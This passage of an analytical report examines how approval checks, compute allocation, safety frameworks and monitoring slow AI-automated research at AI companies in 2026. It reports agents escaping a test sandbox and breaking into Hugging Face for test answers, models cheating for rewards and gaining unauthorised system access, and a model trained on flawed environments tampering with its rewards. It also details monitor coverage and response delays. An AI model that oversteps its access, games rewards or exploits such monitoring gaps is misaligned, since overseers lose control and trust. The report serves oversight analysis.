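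Permission to stop or restart jobs is riskier because many people share a cluster. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been someone else's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more serious internal case. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check caught the commands before they ran.

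### From permission prompts to automated approval

The simplest way to control an agent's actions is a permission prompt. The agent proposes a command, and software checks it against a list of permitted actions. If the command isn't on the list, the agent stops and shows it to the user, who approves or refuses it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, though many such actions are as routine as a simple network request. At that rate, a task of 1,000 actions would stop 72 times, and if the user took five minutes to respond each time, the agent would spend six hours waiting. An agent left running overnight would probably stop soon after the user went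 home.

Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all this waiting would cut sessions to about a fifth of their length. But automated approval removes only the wait for permission, and the figure doesn't separate that from the time people spend reading results or deciding what the agent should do next.

Anthropic introduced its alternative, auto mode, in March 2026. It lets an agent read files and edit code within its project without a check, since people can review and undo those edits. Riskier actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't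 affect its decision.

OpenAI released a similar system, auto-review, in April. A second agent considers what the user intended, what the security policy allows and what the action would probably do. In the breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, auto-review approved 713 of the 720 actions. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped for the user three times. On the same assumptions as before, the average wait during a 1,000-action task would fall from six hours to about a minute and a half, plus the time the automated reviews took.

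By late April, sessions using auto-review produced most of the text that Codex's desktop version processed inside OpenAI. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may already have been heavier users, and the extra pull requests still have to pass code review. Neither company has reported how much sooner a research project finishes when agents stop asking for permission.

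### What automated approval gives up

Many people were barely checking the actions they approved, which weakens the case against automating approval. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, which automates approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

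The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. An engineer who saw a strange command aimed at their own training run would probably do better than 13.6%. The effect of repetition is more convincing. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. People pay more attention to larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A company might get more from its staff by asking them to approve plans and leaving most individual commands to an automated check.

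The automated checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests on staff use of Claude Code, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of those in which an agent had dangerously exceeded its instructions. The 17% figure comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't guarantee security and can't detect a harmful act that stays inside the sandbox.

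Anthropic still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This would cover changes to a cluster running a major training job. Changes to some of the most expensive jobs may therefore still wait for a person to check them, even though auto mode is the default for Claude Code throughout Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of that environment and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

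The agents under test ran without the safeguards OpenAI places around its products, including auto-review. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. So a company can have a good check on its staff's coding agents but not apply it when testing new models.

On July 21, in its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company interrupted other research too, by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the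 internet. OpenAI then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

The later restrictions changed how researchers could work:

- Untrusted code from models has to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network isolation.
- Research clusters can send traffic only to approved destinations, and some projects need individual permission to fetch live web pages.
- Fewer people and programs keep permanent access to sensitive systems, and OpenAI has tightened access to model weights.

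The incident was one reason for the changes, but OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical hacking capabilities. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

### What the new restrictions cost

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority in the move.

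OpenAI later published figures on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. On July 20 the company shut down the service that ran isolated environments for this training, then restored it with tighter limits. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Because the same period included a two-week safety pause, the effect of the access restrictions alone can't be determined from the drop.

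A second set of restrictions gives a clearer measure. From August 7, Astra could run only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is the number of chips that Astra-class models had before and O the number that other models had, then:

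0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

Before the restrictions, other models were therefore using about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra-class models. Of every 100 chips in these workloads, about 25 ran Astra-class models and 75 ran other models. Afterwards, about 10 ran Astra-class models and 88 ran other models, so about 98 of the 100 remained in use.

The restrictions left few chips idle, but they changed what researchers could do with them. The company lost little if the replacement experiments were nearly as valuable, but it lost much more than 2% of its chips' worth if researchers most needed answers about Astra. OpenAI's figures don't show which was the case because they count chips rather than measure what researchers learned. The company also reports that its active experimenters ran more experiments each in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, although its computing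 power had also grown.

Better models may not make these restrictions easier to lift. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day earn the same permissions as employees, removing the extra checks that exist because agents misbehave. But employees face access restrictions too, and even an obedient agent could leak a secret if an attacker hijacked it. In August, OpenAI put its strictest controls on Astra because it was so capable. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the AI evaluation organisation METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, researchers will often face the tightest limits on the models that could help them most.

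## Competition for computing power

An agent with approved code and cluster access still needs chips to run its experiment. Other jobs are usually waiting for the same chips, and someone at the company has to decide which go first.

### The shortage and the division of chips

Chips would be scarce even in a company with perfect rules, because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

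The leading companies can ease some of this competition by buying more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. They can therefore outbid other buyers and grow faster than the chip industry, at least until they hold most of the supply. But new clusters take time to arrive, and until then researchers have to share the chips their company already has.

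A chip shortage limits how much work a company can run, but only losses from how the company divides its chips count as organizational friction. These losses include chips that sit idle while teams negotiate, strong ideas that wait behind weak ones, and hours that researchers spend arguing for a larger share. If a company would still have to turn away nine ideas in ten even if it allocated its chips perfectly, then a long queue for chips is weak evidence of how much it could gain by managing them better.

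### What else needs the chips

Serving customers takes computing power away from an AI company's current research but helps to fund its later research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. A trade-off between serving customers and speeding up the company's own research came up in ten of the interviews. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries, which would make research the better use of the computing power. A startup founder said, by contrast, that companies need "another $20 billion every year" from investors, who want to see revenue grow.

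Large training runs compete with experiments more directly, since both belong to research. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 podcast interview that every team training large models has to decide how much computing power to spend on new ideas and how much on scaling up its best existing idea. Researchers also learn from the large runs, because some methods that look good in small models fail in big ones. A company that used all its chips for small experiments could spend months improving methods that don't work at full size.

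Agents have recently become another large user of computing power, because an agent needs inference for every file it reads and every command it writes. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the company used all its chips this way, however, it would have none left for experiments.

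Outsiders don't know how companies split their chips between these uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose the split and let an independent auditor verify it. In their illustrative example, 64% of chips go to research that makes models more capable, 19% to customers, 4% to checks for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% are idle. Even a company short of chips won't have all of them in use all the time.

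### Shares, queues and budgets

The simplest way to divide chips is to give each team a fixed share, such as 200 chips for the next three months. The team can plan around its share, but its chips may sit idle between experiments while another team has a backlog. Letting other teams borrow idle chips reduces this waste, as long as the owner can get them back quickly.

A shared queue keeps more chips busy. Researchers submit jobs, and software starts them by priority, then by order of arrival. Large jobs are harder to schedule because they need many chips at once. If a job needs 100 chips and only 60 are free, the software either keeps those 60 idle until 40 more are free or gives them to smaller jobs and makes the large one wait longer. Agents add a new difficulty because one researcher with 20 of them can submit more jobs than all their colleagues combined.

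A company can also give teams budgets and let them bid for computing power. A team with an urgent experiment can bid more to run it right away, while a team with a routine one can wait until the price drops. Unlike a queue, bids show how much each team wants the chips. But leaders still have to set the budgets, so teams argue over who deserves the largest budget instead of whose job should run first.

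AI companies may not give a team all the computing power they promised it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%.

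The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's supply tripled every year, the promised amount would equal about 7% of its supply after one year and 2% after two. A four-year total doesn't entitle a team to chips in any given week, so researchers who need an answer before the next training run depend on whoever approves individual requests.

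### Fifty proposals for a thousand chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment uses 100 chips for two days. The company can run ten experiments at once, so it finishes an average of five a day. If its researchers also propose five a day, no experiment has to wait for chips.

If agents raise the number of proposals to 50 a day and the company still finishes five experiments a day, the backlog reaches 900 experiments after 20 days, or 180 days' work. An overloaded code reviewer can read less carefully, but an experiment that needs 200 chip-days can't finish with 20 unless someone redesigns it. In practice the company would reject most proposals, so the value of the agents' extra proposals would depend on how well the company chose among them.

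Suppose that one proposal in ten would improve the model. The company then has several ways to get more from the same chips:

| Approach | Experiments finished per day | Improvements found per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 proposals, run all | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 proposals, pick at random | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 proposals, pick at random, code runs twice as fast | 10 | 1 |
| 50 proposals, test all at a twentieth of the size, then run the best at full size | 50 small and 2.5 full | Up to 2.5 |
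| 50 proposals, pick perfectly | 5 | 5 |

Ten times as many proposals produce no extra improvements if the company chooses among them at random, and ten times as many improvements if it chooses perfectly, because it then runs only the five good ones. Real selection falls somewhere between. Small trial runs help the company choose, but in this example they use half its chips, and the company gets 2.5 improvements a day only if the trials always identify the ideas that work at full size.

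Running the agents also uses the company's chips. If the agents that produce the 50 proposals occupy 200 of the 1,000 chips, the company can finish only four experiments a day. Unless it chose experiments better or made them smaller, it would learn less than it did before it had agents.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its staff, working with highly capable models, had produced far more ideas, tools and simulations "than we have the capacity to pursue". Capacity here includes people's attention as well as chips. The company also wrote that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. This matches the second row of the table, where proposing and writing an experiment now takes little effort but running one takes no less computing power than before.

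### What agents spend

OpenAI has published the best figures on how much inference researchers' agents use. It reported in September that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The Rundown AI reports in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that the median had reached $2,400 by October. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

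The experiment in the example takes 4,800 chip-hours, which would cost $9,600 at $2 per chip-hour. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would use $9,600 of inference in four days, and the heaviest user's in less than half a day. Those prices are probably higher than OpenAI's cost of providing the inference. But when paying customers would have used the same capacity, the price is closer to what the company gives up.

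The growth in agent use matters more than its current level. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds that agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about once a month, which fits a rise from $600 to $2,400 in roughly two months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing roughly triples each year. If agents used 1% of a company's computing power, and their use doubled every month while the total tripled every year, the agents would need all of it in less than eight months.

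Better hardware would delay that date by only about two weeks if OpenAI's supply grew as fast as the world's capacity for running agents. Epoch AI finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. OpenAI will therefore have to slow the growth in agent use or ration agents well before then, and a researcher's agents will compete with their experiments for the same computing budget.

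The division of computing power currently seems to depend heavily on habit. Fortune (2026) reports that heavy users at OpenAI spend more than ten times as much as typical ones, and that most researchers use agents sparingly. If nine people in a team of ten matched the August median and one matched the 90th percentile, that one person would account for 56% of the team's use. This is sensible if the heavy user gets ten times as much done or has a job that suits agents better, but the spending figures can't show whether either is true.

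Researchers appear to value agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Asking how many experiment chips they would give up would be more informative, since agents compete with experiments for chips and only indirectly with people.

### Researchers' own estimates

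Limits on computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, more often than any other limit they counted. Data shortages, by comparison, came up in five. Some interviewees saw the limits on computing power as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought they could prevent explosive growth altogether. The count is a rough guide because the team invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and had one person sort the answers into categories. The interviews also took place about a year before agents started using thousands of dollars of inference per researcher per day.

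Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a March 2024 exercise in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply the company's labour by 900. They guessed that AI progress would speed up by 2 to 20 times. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

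A common formula from economics shows how strong a limit these guesses imply. Let the pace of progress be

G = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is labour, C is computing power and a measures how much labour matters. If C stays the same and L rises 900-fold, a doubling of the pace implies that a is about 0.10, and a 20-fold increase implies about 0.44. Doubling the research staff without buying chips would then raise the pace by 7% at the low end and 36% at the high end. The five were very uncertain, and the scenario gave the company free extra chips to run the copies. A real company would have to take those chips from something else.

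The interviewees disagreed about how much companies would gain from allocating computing power better. One thought the gains would be minimal because companies already work hard to use their chips well, particularly in large experiments. Another expected large gains because parts of a company may pursue work of doubtful value and its leaders can absorb only limited information. That researcher also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies would run anyway. If so, poor allocation wastes a lot of computing power but delays few important results.

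### More researchers with the same chips

A thought experiment about "slow corporations" tests the idea that extra labour is of little use without extra chips. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power and very different amounts of labour:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of staff | Typical of today's AI companies | Similar | Level of the world's 100 best |
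| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people, and it has 2,500 times the normal company's labour. Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, although both can do the same number of calculations. Labour therefore matters even when the total amount of computation is fixed, so the automated company ought to achieve far more than the normal one. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

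One weakness of the comparison is that the slow company has disadvantages besides a lack of labour. It can't complete a normal large training run in a week, and AI researchers have developed their methods for companies with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always had this many chips per person would have learned to use them better. The comparison also assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. Each extra researcher helps a lot when chips sit idle because there are too few researchers, but if the chips are always busy, the only gain is from better planning.

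Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, raises a different objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, arguing that a field can absorb only so much research effort at once. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Effective research effort is therefore the smaller of the effort available and the effort that people and tools can coordinate.

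Some of this limit comes from experiments that must run in sequence. If each two-day experiment depends on the result of the one before, a 30-day month allows 15 rounds, whether the company has 1,000 chips or 100,000. More chips let the company pursue more lines of investigation at once, but each line moves faster only with faster chips or shorter experiments. The rest of the limit comes from coordination. Trammell notes that copies of one model share its biases, so a large group of them may think much more alike than a group of people. For example, fifty proposals from copies of one model might contain only ten distinct ideas.

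Copies of a model also have advantages over people. They can start with the same knowledge and read one another's logs without months of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly the methods of coordination improve:

- If they improve as fast as the supply of research effort, coordination doesn't hold research back.
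- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If they improve only enough to sustain steady growth, automation raises the rate of progress once but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

Trammell says almost nobody has measured this quantity, and he does not predict that it will delay anything. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

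### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The dispute over computing power depends largely on how big an experiment has to be before researchers can trust it. Let R be the computing power a company spends on experiments, F the amount its largest training run takes, and f the fraction of F that an experiment needs to be informative. The number of informative experiments is then:

N = R / (f × F)

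Suppose a company uses 10²⁷ computing operations for experiments, its largest run takes 10²⁶, and each experiment has to be 1% of that size. The company can run 1,000 experiments. If its next model takes ten times as much computing power and the 1% rule still applies, the same computing budget is enough for only 100. But if experiments can stay at their old size, the company can still run 1,000, however large the final model becomes.

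Chan and colleagues treat this as decisive for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause one if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they would have to. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions.

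Several known methods may work only on larger models, so small experiments could miss their value. One researcher interviewed by Forethought pointed out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models could have dropped it.

Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026 with agents that studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using only about $18,000 of computing. But Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products, so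 the agents' success in small experiments did not remove the need for a large one.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how an important method could escape notice. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A 10% gain in the small run could look like chance. Davidson agrees that methods like this weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He believes companies measure the progress of their methods every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale can't account for much of the measured progress.

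A company chooses the size of its largest run. If F stays about the same while the company's supply of chips grows several-fold a year, the company can run a larger number of informative experiments each year even if f never falls. It could also train a smaller model than its chips allow, in order to run more experiments close to that model's full size.

Better measurement could make small experiments more useful. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that researchers can use the model's errors at this task to forecast how strong it will be after pretraining. The measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage, so a company may need larger experiments to judge changes to that stage.

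Agents can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 its best model averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these results don't translate into a real training speed-up, since they depend on how inefficient the original code was. Code that a company has already spent years improving will have much less waste to remove.

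Choosing the right experiments may be harder than running them with little compute. Two people interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that AI could already generate plenty of research ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, in which case a modest improvement in selection would help as much as adding a great many chips. Another thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

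The companies have records that could settle much of this. They know which ideas they tested on small models, how large the gains looked, and what happened when they used those ideas in a full training run. Davidson has asked them to publish data on how their methods perform at different scales, and Chan and colleagues want to know how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. With both sets of data, outsiders could begin to estimate how many of the experiments now waiting for chips are worth running.

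## Company safety rules that slow internal use of AI

An agent with approved code, cluster access and enough chips may still have to wait for the company to decide whether the agent's model is safe to use. AI companies describe how they make that decision in their safety frameworks.

### How a framework delays research

Suppose a company finishes training a new model, and its researchers want to run thousands of agents on it. Safety staff spend two weeks testing what the model can do and whether it misbehaves. They find that it has crossed a threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised extra precautions, so engineers spend another two weeks adding security controls and monitoring. A senior officer then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agents can start.

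The researchers can keep working with the previous model during those four weeks. They lose 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 weeks of work if the new model would raise their output by 20%, and four weeks if it would double their output. They lose more from a pause in training, since it postpones the new model and every later one that builds on it.

The company can't know that a model behaves well until it has tested the model, so testing would delay internal use of even a perfectly behaved one. Better models could speed up the tests but wouldn't remove the need for them.

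### What Anthropic has promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It will also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

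Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To achieve that in one year with computing power still growing only threefold, researchers would have to improve efficiency 27-fold (81 / 3), which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

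In July, Anthropic added that AI does not cross this threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A company could therefore stay below the threshold while agents did much of its research, if review queues and chip shortages cancelled out the gains from those agents.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop work. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations:

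- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument. It must then match their precautions before going on.

In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

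The rules that apply to internal use mostly require companies to analyse risks and publish the results. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes any model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The deadline applies to models already in internal use, so researchers can use the model while colleagues write the analysis.

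### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to Fortune (2026), a High rating should also lead to protections against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour when staff use the model heavily for research.

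OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, and that leadership makes the final decision. The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

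| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties for internal use | Publish risk analyses; delay development in two situations that depend on competitors | Protect against misbehaviour in heavy research use at High; add safeguards during development at Critical |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
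| How the rules can change | The board approves changes that the same two officers propose, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI may adjust safeguards in response to a competitor's release |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer also settles questions about what the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. As a further check, at least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and anyone at the company can report a suspected breach anonymously.

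Both companies keep these voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic handles legal definitions in its own compliance documents. The state laws require a company to follow the framework they mandate, so breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be illegal.

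### Decisions that people still make

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, uses the word "handoff" for the transfer of work, review and decisions in AI research from people to agents. It finds that decisions have moved least. Chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers and safety committees still make the choices that would be costly or hard to reverse. Such choices include whether to:

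- start an expensive pretraining run;
- scale up an experiment;
- deploy a model inside or outside the company;
- weaken the oversight of agents.

OpenAI likewise wrote in September that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

How much human approval slows research depends on how often the decision comes up. If executives take a week to approve a training run that lasts 13 weeks, they add less than 8% to its length. But if a committee meets once a week to decide which experiments to scale up, a result waits three and a half days on average, which is longer than many experiments take. A company in a hurry would therefore save the most time by handing frequent, smaller decisions to agents first.

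Pistillo and colleagues see early signs of this in one Anthropic project, where agents designed every experiment and people contributed only the overall direction. In line with Amdahl's law, they expect the pressure to grow as companies automate more of the other steps. They also warn that a bad high-level decision may be harder to spot than a bad line of code. For example, an agent that chose research projects could favour model designs that are hard to monitor.

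### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted costly work for safety reasons in 2026. The table combines OpenAI's accounts from August and September with Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several entries concern the companies' reinforcement learning environments.

| When | What the company stopped or undid | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
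| February | Anthropic discarded recent training of its Mythos Preview model | The model was learning to cheat for rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Many environments had faults | About a month |
| July to August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
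| Around August | Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks |
| From August 7 | OpenAI moved Astra to higher-security environments | Early evidence of critical hacking ability | Much of the work was still paused on August 18 |
| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence that its models were aligned | Still on hold on August 18 |

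Anthropic's April freeze resembles the code review problem. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its checks could handle, and a person had to judge each one the automated system flagged. During the freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using and required each repaired one to pass a new review before it returned to training. Even after the freeze, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

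The freeze probably saved some time too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It had shown nothing as severe before this training. Because faulty environments can spoil a model, Anthropic might otherwise have had to do some of that month's work later, with more effort. The February rollback was a small example of this.

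Starting in April, Anthropic also redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't said how much research this delayed.

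OpenAI reported that Astra-class models' use of chips fell 59.2% after it restricted Astra on August 7, and that other models took up most of the freed chips. But the fall was measured from an unusual baseline. Astra research had already shrunk, and between July 20 and August 6 OpenAI used most of the computing power in Astra-class experiments to test its new safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that anyone who wants to control the pace of AI development should consider how companies will use the chips that restrictions free up. A rule that covers only the most capable model may therefore slow research on that model far more than it slows the company as a whole.

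*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, only 27 days after tightening its controls. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released the model without the tighter controls.

### How companies monitor their agents

People read very little of what agents do inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there are between 50 million and 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million. At OpenAI, the monitors pass between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions to people.

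Reading every transcript that the monitors flag would take a large staff. At half an hour each, 100,000 transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or a full working week for 1,250 people. Anthropic instead uses AI to filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then choose which to read. This saves time, but the reviewers may never see a case that the filter wrongly discards.

OpenAI described its new monitoring system in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless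 they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under those targets, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem. Anthropic is stricter in its high-risk hacking tests, where a classifier blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This prevents more harm, but every false alarm ends a legitimate task, which OpenAI's procedure would let continue while people investigate.

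Monitoring also uses chips. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. If the supply of chips is fixed, a company that could run 120 agents without monitoring could run only 100 with it, a loss of about 17%. From August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which includes most of what a research agent does.

Still, monitoring probably speeds up research compared with the realistic alternatives. Both companies widened their monitoring while training was paused, and Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning once a new classifier was in place. Losing 17% of agent capacity slows research much less than stopping the work or asking a person to approve each risky action. But if models learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitors, a company that relies on monitoring will have to find another safeguard or slow down.

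### Real brakes or promises that yield

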